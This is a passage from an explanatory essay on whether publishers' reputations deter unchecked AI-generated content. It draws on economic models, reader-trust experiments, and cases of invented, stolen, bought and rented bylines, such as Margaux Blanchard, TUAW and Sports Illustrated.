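The dues lower the average payoff, and they lower it more when turnover is higher. If a share α of the players leaves in each round, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent. It is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change) does significantly better. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start again as a newcomer,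 and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to take from newcomers and give to established players.

When a pharmacist starts a careful site about medicines, readers can't at first tell it from a throwaway one. She gets few visitors, and readers go to established health sites instead. A search engine that ranks new sites low puts them at the same disadvantage on a much larger scale.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways of sparing honest newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, which deters cheats by making it expensive to replace a name. It works poorly when some people are much richer than others, because a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. On the web, a fee high enough to worry the owner of 290,000 recipe posts would probably stop a village history society from publishing.

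They prefer pseudonyms that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies the pseudonym, using encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature comes through onto a letter the signer never reads. Nearly full cooperation is then possible again, and nobody has to reveal a legal identity.

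### Does the name have to be a legal one?

A pseudonym is a sufficient stake if it would be hard to replace. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people care about the reputation of their pseudonyms much as they care about their own. Mary Ann Evans had good reason to protect the name George Eliot, because readers admired George Eliot's novels and would have thought less of George Eliot after a bad one. In the 1780s Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison shared the name Publius for their essays on the American constitution. A group of French mathematicians published under the name Nicolas Bourbaki, and other mathematicians took Bourbaki for a single distinguished scholar.

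Brennan and Pettit also explain that a new pseudonym deserves less trust than an old one because its user has no reputation under that name to lose. Walter Scott was already known as a poet when he published his first novel, *Waverley*, anonymously. Had it failed, he could have gone back to poetry with his reputation intact. This protection ends once a pseudonym becomes famous, because a bad book would then damage the author's reputation under that name.

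A legal name usually puts more at risk. Brennan and Pettit think that good reputations in different parts of life reinforce one another, so a person known as both a fine doctor and a fine writer gains more esteem than the two reputations would bring separately. By the same reasoning, a doctor who gives careless advice on a blog under her own name can also damage her standing at the hospital. Their argument rests on literary history and plausible psychology, though, and measurements of how people behave under different naming rules are mixed.

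The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules for reader comments twice. Until December 2013 people could comment under any name and easily switch to another. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook but let them use a pseudonym. From June 2014 comments appeared under Facebook names. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (*Deliberation and Identity Rules*, 2020) collected more than 45 million comments and scored how complex their reasoning was, using a formula that counts long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps".

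The scores rose when pseudonyms became harder to replace and fell when Facebook names appeared. The rise was about as large among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, so it was not simply due to trolls leaving. Moore and colleagues distinguish a durable name, which is hard to replace, from a connected one, which links what someone writes to family, friends and work. Their results suggest that durability improved the comments and that connection did not improve them further.

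This is only moderate evidence about factual accuracy. A complex comment can be wrong, and a language model can now easily produce words like "because". The comparison after the second change also relies on a much smaller group of 8,805 people, because the researchers could not match most of the old accounts to the new ones.

Evidence from Sweden bears more directly on accuracy, and it favours legal identity. In 2014 journalists obtained data that let them identify people who had joined the discussion forum Flashback before March 2007, but not those who joined later. *The Effect of Anonymity in Social Media on Fake News Sharing* (Jansson and von Essen, 2026) compares the two groups across 1.98 million posts. Members at risk of exposure cut their references to fake-news sites by about a quarter of the average, but not their references to legitimate news. The effect was concentrated in discussions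 of immigration and domestic politics, where being named is especially embarrassing, so it might be smaller for topics such as recipes.

Identifying speakers by their legal names can also add to the spread of false claims in a polarised society, according to *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay describes how people on social media perform for relatives, colleagues and old schoolfriends all at once. Someone who posts under her own name may protect her reputation with her political friends by repeating what they believe.

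South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them, until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. According to Makridis, commenting declined under the rule, and there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts fell substantially. Makridis concludes that accountability depends less on public naming than on lasting standing and credible sanctions. When someone asks about ibuprofen, a pseudonymous pharmacist with ten years of public answers may therefore have more at stake than a named author who appeared last week.

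### Newspapers without bylines and an encyclopedia without an editor

A reader does not always need to know who wrote an article, if someone else does. *The Economist* has published its articles unsigned for most of its history. The Trust Project's profile, *The Economist Group*, describes a newspaper without bylines that speaks with a collective voice. In a passage that the literary blog HTMLGiant reproduced in *Economist on anonymous* (2010), the paper says it does this mainly because it believes that "what is written is more important than who writes it".

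Anonymity also lets the newsroom check and improve every text collectively, according to the journalism scholar Ángel Arrese, whom Talking Biz News quotes. A mistake then damages the newspaper's name, which is worth far more than most individual journalists' names. Writers whom readers cannot identify are still accountable to their editors, who know who they are and can correct or dismiss them.

Publishing under a group name can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Klein and Leffler note that when customers cannot tell which firm made a product, a firm that cuts quality spreads the cost over the whole industry. The same could happen inside a newspaper if nobody kept track of who wrote what, because each careless writer would slightly damage a reputation that all the writers share. *The Economist*, which doesn't name most of its writers, avoids this because it has editors. The linked recipe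 sites name their authors but apparently have no editors.

Wikipedia depends even less on what individual writers stake. Most of its editors use pseudonyms, and many would lose little if their accounts disappeared. It relies more on other volunteers, who can see every change, ask for a published source and undo the edit. This reduces G in the condition above, because a false sentence that another editor deletes within minutes reaches few readers, and the person who added it gains very little. Makridis cites research that credits the survival of projects such as Wikipedia to how their rules have developed, rather than to openness alone.

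This kind of checking takes volunteers' time, and looking up a reference now takes far longer than generating one. A process that worked when writing and checking took similar effort may therefore fall behind, particularly on topics that few people watch.

### When the stake is too small

The inequality describes a publisher who would cheat whenever it was profitable, but many people check their facts out of pride or concern for their readers. An anonymous site may belong to a retired pharmacist who is as careful as any hospital. A small stake therefore doesn't prove that a page is wrong, but it means readers have to rely on the owner's conscience, which they know nothing about.

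A large stake is not always enough either, because the condition depends on how likely exposure is and how much of the name's value it destroys. For the health publisher that saves 300,000 euros by skipping its checks, the chance of exposure that makes care worthwhile varies widely:

| What happens after exposure | Loss in euros | Care pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| The name loses all its value | 2,000,000 | 15% |
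| Half the extra income disappears | 1,000,000 | 30% |
| All of it disappears, but the publisher had only two years left | 347,000 | 86% |
| All of it disappears, but the publisher had only one year left | 182,000 | Never |
| A twentieth of the extra income disappears | 100,000 | Never |

Exposure may also be very unlikely, because a patient whose kidneys get worse may blame age rather than the page about ibuprofen. In Shapiro's model, the premium needed to pay for a 50-euro check rises from 5 euros to about 80 if customers take ten years instead of one to discover whether an article was checked. It rises to 50 if they have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out each year. Few publishers could charge that much. Reputation therefore works better for recipes, which readers can test the same evening, than for advice whose effects appear slowly.

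Competitors, journalists and medical researchers can find errors so that readers don't have to, and they have more reason to check a well-known hospital's pages than an unknown site's. A well-known publisher is therefore more likely to have its errors exposed, and it has more to lose when that happens.

A publisher in financial trouble has less to lose, as the two rows about closure show. Klein and Leffler argue that if everyone knew exactly when a firm would close, customers would refuse to pay a premium in its last year. The firm would then have no future premium to protect in the year before, so customers would refuse to pay one then either, and so on back to the beginning. Uncertainty about the closing date prevents this. Even so, a newspaper that has lost most of its advertising and may not survive the next two years has a strong incentive to fill its site with unchecked generated text,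 and readers will go on trusting the familiar name for some time. Friedman and Resnick mention work showing that the chance to sell a name can give a departing owner a reason to protect its reputation, although the buyer may then deplete it.

The condition also assumes that readers punish errors, but some would rather have a source that agrees with them. If a site's audience wants confirmation that a vaccine is dangerous, its owner loses readers by publishing an accurate correction. The owner then protects a valuable name by leaving the error in place. Even readers with no such preference may not react much. If only one in twenty leaves after a serious mistake, the health publisher loses 100,000 euros but has saved 300,000 by not checking.

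## Do readers notice sources and reward the reliable ones?

A good reputation is worth protecting only if readers notice who published a page and return to publishers that check what they publish. In the last example, this earned a health publisher an extra 200,000 euros a year, but that figure was invented, and real readers may be much less attentive. The best evidence that readers reward a reliable source comes from people who were already paying for one.

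### A quiz for newspaper subscribers

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper. In February and March 2025, it invited subscribers by email, and 1% of visitors to its site by pop-up, to take a short quiz, and 17,199 people did.

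About half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The others saw similar pairs of real photographs and were asked to name the countries where they were taken. People got 28% of the AI questions right, little better than guessing among the four possible answers, and 88% of the geography questions. The AI quiz was meant to make people realise that they could not tell which pictures were AI-generated.

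The intervention worked, at least for a while. Concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, although it was already close to the top of the scale. Trust fell slightly in all six news outlets and platforms in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, whose rating fell by about 0.02 points from the control group's 2.91 out of 3.

People's behaviour went the other way. In *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the team could match about 6,000 participants to the newspaper's records. In the three days after the quiz, daily visits by those who had taken the AI version rose by 2.5% compared with the control group. Five months later, roughly 4.1% of the control group had cancelled their subscriptions, against 2.9% of the AI group, so the AI version cut cancellations by almost a third. The team had registered visits and subscriptions as main outcomes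 before the quiz began, so it did not choose them after seeing the results.

The researchers estimate that the extra loyalty would bring the newspaper 456,000 euros a year. That estimate is based on a difference of about 36 subscribers, or 1.2 percentage points in a group of about 3,000. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be between about 0.3 and 2.1 points.

### How trust can fall while demand rises

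Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet gives them a signal with some random error. The larger the error's variance, the less readers want the outlet. Generative AI would add variance Δ to every outlet's signal, but a trustworthy outlet can keep part of it out, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1.

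For example, suppose a newspaper's variance is 1, the rest of the web's is 2, and readers divide their attention in inverse proportion to variance, so the newspaper gets two thirds of it. Now suppose new error adds 2 to the web's variance (Δ = 2), raising it to 4. If the newspaper keeps out three quarters of that error (α = 0.25), its own variance rises to only 1.5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but its share of their attention rises to 73%.

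If the newspaper keeps out none of the new error, its variance rises to 3 and its share drops to 57%, because the same amount of new error does proportionally more damage to an outlet that had little before. In this example, the newspaper gains share only if it keeps out more than half of the new error. A reliable publisher therefore does not automatically benefit from a worse web, and it loses its advantage if it starts to fill its pages with unchecked text.

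When outlets in the model set their own prices, trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more. That would raise V, the value of a good name, and the incentive to check. But the experiment does not test this part of the model. The quiz changed what readers thought about pictures on the web, while the newspaper's accuracy and the amount people said they would pay for news stayed the same.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about people using search engines. It used pictures, and people may react differently when they learn that they cannot recognise generated text. About 94% of those who took the quiz already subscribed, and about half were 60 or older. Among the readers whose visits the team could track, only heavy users came more often, while light users, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. The extra visits faded and were statistically indistinguishable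 from zero after the first five days. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust.

The same newspaper has since run a much larger trial. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the trial randomly assigned about 150,000 subscribers to three groups. One received an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another an ordinary news story, and the third no email. The trial ended in October 2025, but the registry lists no results, and the team did not mention any when it presented the first experiment in July 2026. Any results would again cover only existing subscribers.

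### Publishers' names next to headlines

Most experiments on source cues use headlines on social media, where people see many publishers they did not choose. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 562 Americans 24 actual headlines, half of them false, in the form of Facebook posts. Participants saw either no publisher, a web address in small grey type, or a banner with the publisher's logo. How the publisher was shown had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or on whether they would share them. A repeat with 1,845 people, comparing the grey type with the banner, also found no significant effect on either.

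Dias and colleagues have a better explanation than readers ignoring sources for why source names can have little effect. They asked some people how much they trusted 60 news sites, and others how accurate 600 headlines from those sites seemed without the source shown. Trust in a site correlated with the perceived accuracy of its headlines (0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another). Distrusted sites mostly published implausible headlines, so seeing the site's name gave readers little new information.

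In a final experiment with 2,007 people, seeing the source's name changed how accurate a headline seemed when the two did not fit. A plausible headline seemed less accurate when it came from a site people distrusted, and an implausible one seemed more accurate when it came from a mainstream publisher.

This didn't necessarily help them. The researchers checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false. They could not settle the other 21. Readers who marked down all 120 would have rejected more true headlines than false ones.

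The headlines in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, when readers could often recognise an unreliable site by what it wrote. Language models can now make any site's headlines plausible, so plausible headlines from unreliable sites may become normal. Publishers' names should then matter more than they did in the experiments, but only to readers who have an opinion of the publisher.

When people do have an opinion of a source, it can strongly affect whether they believe a report. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, showed British participants Facebook-style posts about science. Posts from BBC News and the Daily Mail covered the same scientific article in similar words. Of those who saw the BBC post, 90.7% correctly judged the content valid, compared with 77.3% for the Daily Mail post. Most participants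 trusted the BBC and few trusted the Daily Mail. Trust in the source helped people judge the content correctly here, and distrust led some to reject an accurate report.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Some saw a label for the outlet's political bias, and others saw ChatGPT's assessment of credibility, which influenced them more. This is a weak test of whether people care who checks their news, because the outlet labels described bias rather than reliability.

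### Ratings in the search results

Readers who don't know a publisher could rely on somebody else's opinion of it. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects errors and discloses its owners. In search results and social media feeds, its browser extension puts a green shield next to sites that score 60 or more and a red one next to those that score lower.

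Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension on Americans in the summer of 2020. They paid a random group to install it, surveyed 3,337 people twice, and had web browsing records for 968 of them. Failure to install the extension does not explain the limited average effects, since 95% of the treatment group had it running at the start and 80% still had it in the last week.

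After three to four weeks, the people with shields were reading news of about the same quality as the people without them. No effect on their reading exceeded 0.08 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.09. Belief in false stories about Covid and the Black Lives Matter movement did not change, nor did trust in the media.

One reason is that most people had little to improve. More than 65% had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial. Among the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the shields were on and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the shields stopped working, which might mean that they had learned something. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a tenth of 968 people is a small group, so the finding is tentative.

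In search, a more important reason is that participants spent little time on Google's results pages. The median was only a few seconds a day, and the mean was 1.6 minutes. Someone who clicks the first or second result after a glance is unlikely to compare shields. The trial also covers only news sites. A patient's page about ibuprofen, or one of 26,000 recipes, usually has no such rating.

### Looking up who runs a site

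When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar page, they open new tabs to find out what others say about the people behind it, rather than studying the page itself for signs of quality. Researchers call this habit lateral reading. A patient who searched for the name of the anonymous site about ibuprofen would probably find nothing, and that alone would be a reason to go to the hospital's page.

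School pupils can learn lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a randomised trial across an urban school district, in which classes that practised the method became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content. In a 2023 Education Week opinion piece, probably about the same trial, one of the researchers goes further, writing that pupils in Lincoln, Nebraska, nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices after their ordinary teachers taught them the method.

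The gains are smaller for adults. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One group learned to look up the outlet and another learned to search for the claim itself. Both became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the effects were not distinguishable from zero, and two weeks later neither group did better than the control group. A single session cannot replace the hours of practice that pupils get in a school course.

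Panizza and colleagues also tested a lighter version, a pop-up with tips that people read for about eleven seconds. In their second experiment, 3,003 British adults each judged one science post from a publisher most of them did not know, and they could leave the page to look things up. Some saw the tips, some received double pay if they judged correctly, and some got both.

| What participants got | Median time on the post | Share who judged it correctly |
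|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 33 seconds | 64.6% |
| Tips on lateral reading | 34 seconds | 66.2% |
| Double pay for a right answer | 48 seconds | 71.2% |
| Both | 58 seconds | 72.9% |

The tips alone made no significant difference to the share of right answers, though they slightly improved a finer score that also counted how sure people were. The money helped more. People seem to have already known some ways of checking and used them when they had an incentive. A patient worried about her kidneys may well have a stronger motive than someone offered double pay on a five-minute survey, but most everyday searches matter less than hers.

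In the first experiment, which mixed well-known and unknown publishers, the tips led 6.7% of people to look further when they trusted the source and 20% when they did not know it. Checking unfamiliar sources more often is sensible, but four in five people who had just read the advice still did not follow it for a publisher they had never heard of.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, a 2023 study, found that people who searched online to check a false article could end up believing it more. The researchers used NewsGuard's scores to measure the quality of the search results people saw. That quality is the weak point of lateral reading, because a reader who leaves a page to check it relies on whatever the search engine shows her next. If those pages are also machine-generated, she may mistake repetition for confirmation.

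### What an honest label costs

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested how readers respond when a publisher discloses that it used a language model. In mid-2024 they showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

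People rated the labelled article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but they supported it just as much and worried no more about misinformation in general.

Some participants had first read a short text explaining that news media use generative AI. Judging from the figures, the label lowered scores by about 0.08 points among them and about 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If they are right, the label's effect should have shrunk since 2024 as people got used to these tools, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a comparable sample.

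Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found in a laboratory study that a more detailed label about AI use reduced readers' trust, even though it stated that people had reviewed the article. They recruited 40 people and excluded six who had not noticed or read a disclosure. Everyone first read articles without a disclosure, presented as coming from a single news outlet. One group then saw a one-line note about AI, while the other saw a longer note that also described what the tool had done and gave an address for reporting errors.

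With no disclosure, half of the participants said they would subscribe to the outlet. This fell to 44% with a one-line disclosure and 28% with a detailed one. Trust in lifestyle articles also fell with the detailed disclosure, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but trust in political articles did not. Participants checked an article's source more often when they saw either disclosure, though in interviews they mostly attributed this to interest in the topic.

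Only 16 people saw the short note and 18 the long one, and the drop in subscriptions was clearly significant only for articles that AI had largely written. Some of the decline could be fatigue, because the session without a disclosure always came first. Even so, the note that offered the most accountability, with a human check and somewhere to complain, did worst, although about two thirds of the participants said they preferred it.

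The likely reason is that readers take "generated" to mean "unreviewed". Prajod and colleagues cite earlier experiments on headlines in which people apparently took the label to mean that a machine had done everything without supervision. Suppose the hospital states on its patient page that a model drafted the text and a pharmacist corrected it, while the anonymous site publishes unchecked generated text without a label. Readers trust the hospital's page less because of its label and assume that a person wrote the other page.

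This gives an accountable publisher a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In an invented example, if disclosure cost the health publisher 4% of its extra income and being caught concealing AI use cost half of that income, keeping quiet would pay as long as the chance of discovery stayed below 8%. An anonymous site has almost nothing to lose either way. Readers could reverse the incentive by treating disclosure as a sign that a publisher expects questions, but the experiments give little indication that they do.

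### Suspicion without a label

Publishers cannot entirely avoid the penalty by saying nothing about AI use, because some readers will suspect it anyway. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) covers 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though this is based on only 37 reviews.

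Some of these readers were judging the source. In three of the 36 accusations that Dibia analysed in detail, the main argument was that the author could not be found or did not exist. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers. Other readers used "AI" to mean bad writing. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

Accused books did not rank lower on the bestseller lists than the others, and the most accused book still had 4.1 stars. However, a sample of bestsellers cannot show the full harm, because it would leave out any book whose sales suspicion had ruined.

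One experiment has examined how false suspicions about pictures affect a publisher, but there is no comparable experiment on text. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from the website The Conversation, with either the original photograph or a matching AI-generated one. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% thought it was AI-generated. People who believed the picture was generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. But the belief was not assigned at random, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures.

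Across all participants, the generated picture and the label made little difference to sign-ups, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3%. Publishers may therefore lose more when readers suspect that a picture is generated than when a label discloses it.

### Readers who know the publisher and readers who don't

Whether readers already knew the source can explain the apparent contradiction between these results. Süddeutsche Zeitung subscribers had read the paper long enough to think well of it, so they turned to it when the quiz made the rest of the web look worse. None of their extra visits came through social media. British readers of the two science posts could likewise draw on opinions of the BBC and the Daily Mail that they had formed over years.

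Someone who searches for ibuprofen and ramipril may see a hospital she knows among the results and can then rely on her past experience of it. If she recognises none of the names, she probably won't look up the publisher, and she decides within seconds using only what the page shows her about its author.

In an October 2026 experiment, *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, participants from 27 countries rated medical posts on social media. Having "Dr." or "MD" in the sender's name made a significant difference to how credible a post seemed. A link to a scientific source supporting the claim did not, and neither did a relevant medical background in the sender's profile. The study was small and exploratory, so it could have missed a modest effect of the link. But anyone can add "Dr." to a name, and only the link would have let readers check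 the claim.

The reward for being reliable therefore goes mainly to publishers that readers already know, which adds to the disadvantage that careful newcomers face.

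## How can a good name be faked, bought or used up?

Readers reward publishers they already know, so a known name is worth stealing. A name on a page is good evidence only if it belongs to a real person or organisation that approved the page and still does the checking that earned the reputation. People get round these conditions by inventing an author, stealing a real author's name, buying an established site, copying one, renting space on one, or no longer checking what their own site publishes.

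### Invented authors

From April 2025, at least six British and American outlets published articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who seems never to have existed. Most of the articles quoted people whom nobody could trace. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, describes how the trade paper Press Gazette exposed her. In August she offered Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, a report from Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on donated bodies. Furedi could find no such town. He asked to see the public records requests she had mentioned, and when she ignored the question, he alerted Press Gazette. Business Insider had carried two of her personal essays for four months, and took them down two and a half hours after Press Gazette asked about them.

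The technology magazine Wired had already caught her in May, but only after publishing her feature about couples who marry inside video games. According to Tobitt, in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, she could not give the details that the payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Wired removed it after two weeks and later admitted that it had skipped the fact-check and senior edit that new contributors should get. At the time, Wired told readers only that the article fell short of its standards, so other editors had no warning about her.

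Business Insider then searched its archive and removed 38 essays. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes a father who wrote about two daughters and a son, then about his "sons" four months later, and whose family photograph came from another man's essay in a British newspaper. The oldest of the removed essays dated from April 2024 and had been online for well over a year. The site publishes about 70,000 articles a year, so the removed essays were roughly one in 2,600 of its articles from that period, not counting any the search missed.

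Each published article made the next one easier to place, because Blanchard sent new editors links to her earlier work. One editor had turned her down after noticing that she had pasted her name over the real authors' names on two scholarly papers. He commented below Press Gazette's story that he might have believed her if he had first seen her articles in well-known publications.

Daniel Robson, a self-described journalist, placed more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets before the news site Türkiye Today received a strange pitch from him in 2026 and found that his evidence did not hold up. Several of the outlets then took his work down because they could not verify who he was (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026, *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*). In *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, the editor of the magazine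 Policy Options says he accepted Robson partly because other outlets had, and that "publication itself becomes a credential". In Goldman's terms, a second outlet that publishes whoever the first one published adds no evidence.

### Stolen names

In June 2026 the news section of the journal Science published an article about heartbeats and the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist who had not written it. Someone had used her name and work history, and had dealt with the editors and the scientists quoted entirely by email.

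Cutts (2026) reconstructs the timeline in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*. The article appeared on 19 June. On 24 August the impostor pitched another story to Nature. Two experienced editors there, one of whom knew Williams personally, needed several rounds of emails to realise something was wrong. They told Williams, who posted warnings on LinkedIn. An editor at Science saw the warnings, and the journal removed the article on 16 September, 89 days after publication.

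Readers apparently lost little, as Science found no specific errors, although two of the quotations came from other writers' stories. Williams says the first draft was badly written and the editors had to rework it several times. The journal suffered some embarrassment and is trying to recover its £1,000 fee. Williams had more to lose, and in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* she wonders how many editors now have her on a mental list of people to avoid. She reported the theft to the British police, who closed the case quickly, and nobody has identified the impostor.

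A stolen name puts the risk on the wrong person. A bad article would damage Williams's reputation even though she could neither check nor stop it, while the person who decided what went into it would risk nothing.

The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) closed in 2015, and in 2024 a new owner acquired its web address but not its archive. 404 Media reported that the owner ran old articles through a summarising tool and republished the results under the original writers' names, with AI-generated portraits. One of those writers, Christina Warren, found her name on more than 1,500 articles, according to *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. She exposed the site about a week after the new posts began, and the owner then replaced the real names with invented ones but kept the biographies and pictures.

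### Bought names

Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three brothers, bought working publications, whereas TUAW's new owner had bought a web address and stolen its former writers' identities. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the news site Futurism, Dupré and Christian (2026) found that the company acquired specialist sites on subjects such as space travel and parenting and filled them with thousands of generated articles a month. Former insiders said it had dismissed a large share of its writers by mid-2024.

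In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its sites, a figure that outsiders cannot easily verify. If a thousand views earned $5 in advertising (an invented rate), that would be $250,000 a month, or $6 million over two years. A buyer also doesn't have to build a reputation as a careful newcomer would, because readers go on trusting a name that somebody else made trustworthy.

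One of the brothers, Justin Brown, admitted to Futurism that until May 2026 many of the named writers were not real people and some of their credentials were false. He said the company had since begun correcting old articles and that human editors now approved new ones. Futurism found that apparently machine-generated articles, including personal essays, were still appearing under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team". The company reportedly stopped publishing after the investigation.

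Smaller buyers look for names that have lapsed. After The Hairpin, a blog for women, closed, the Serbian entrepreneur Nebojša Vujinović bought its domain and filled it with generated articles. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, he says he buys one to ten established sites a day. Kate Knibbs of Wired reported that he has over 2,000 sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and a former official Vatican site, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

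Buying and stealing a good name can also go together. Clickout Media, an agency that specialises in search rankings, took over three gaming sites, including Esports Insider, and up to 20 staff are believed to have lost their jobs. Ben Touati left Esports Insider in March 2026, and months later 28 casino articles appeared under his name on its German-language sites, according to Press Gazette findings reported in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer's byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

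### Copied sites

People can fake a newspaper's good name by imitating its website. A Russian campaign known as Doppelganger registered web addresses that looked like those of Bild, the Guardian and other newspapers, copied their design, and published false articles about the war in Ukraine. The campaign had been running since at least May 2022, and EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, described it that September. In 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 addresses connected with it.

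The real newspapers were not involved, and readers who noticed the web address could tell a copy from the original. The copies relied on people who followed a link from social media and recognised the logo. A search engine should be harder to fool, because a newly registered address has none of the links that the original has collected over decades.

### Rented names

A reputable site can also host pages that someone else produced. Readers, and sometimes search engines, then give those pages the credit the site earned with its own work.

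In November 2023 Futurism found product reviews on Sports Illustrated's website credited to authors who did not exist. One author's portrait was for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. Tobitt reports that the publisher, Arena Group, said it had licensed the reviews from another company, AdVon Commerce. AdVon assured Arena that people had written them and that the pen names protected the writers' privacy, but two sources told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership, but did not say in its statement how long the reviews had been online.

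It hardly matters who wrote the reviews. Sports Illustrated's journalists had spent decades building the magazine's reputation, and a contractor with no such record was using its name to sell products. The journalists' union said they were "horrified".

Some businesses benefit from a publication's good name without paying for it. In 2026, outlets including Forbes, Vice and Tom's Guide quoted an art therapist, Dr Eleni Nicolaou, more than 30 times on subjects from crying to which paint colour calms a dog. Her profile linked her to a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. The service that connected her with journalists removed her after finding that her details were false.

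### Names spent by their owners

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real novelists with books they had never written. The paper had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company, whose freelance writer had used AI without checking its output properly. The Sun-Times said it ran the supplement "without review from our editorial team". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it as well. Readers caught the mistake within days because anyone who looked for one of the novels could find that it didn't exist. A wrong statement about ibuprofen and kidneys would probably have lasted much longer because it is harder to check.

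The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and now requires outside material to meet the paper's own standards and carry a label. King Features dropped the freelancer, who publicly accepted the blame. The people who lost something were identifiable, but two newspapers' names had still appeared on pages that nobody at either paper seems to have checked.

Editorial review does not always stop a trusted publication from putting its name on inaccurate machine-generated articles. The technology site CNET began publishing financial explainers drafted by an AI tool in November 2022. Its editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts, which would have given readers who knew this a reason to trust the articles. After outsiders pointed out errors in one article in January 2023, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them.

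Owners can also use up a good name gradually. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reported in October 2026 that one person was producing most of the business news site, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under ten minutes per story, including any checking.

### Did having something to lose deter anyone?

| Case | Time before exposure | What gave it away |
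|---|---|---|
| Margaux Blanchard | Two weeks at Wired, four months at Business Insider | Payment details; a town that did not exist |
| Caroline Williams's impostor | 89 days | Editors who warned the real Williams |
| Brown Brothers Media | About two years | Journalists and former staff |
| Doppelganger | At least four months | Web addresses that did not match |
| Sports Illustrated's reviewers | Not disclosed | A portrait on sale elsewhere |
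| Chicago Sun-Times | Days | Readers who looked for the books |

Accountability did not prevent any of these cases, for different reasons. Blanchard and Williams's impostor used throwaway names and so had little to lose. Wired and Science had valuable names to protect, but the danger must have seemed unlikely, and skipping one fact-check usually does a magazine no harm. Brown Brothers Media knew what it was doing and earned income from it for two years before anyone described it publicly.

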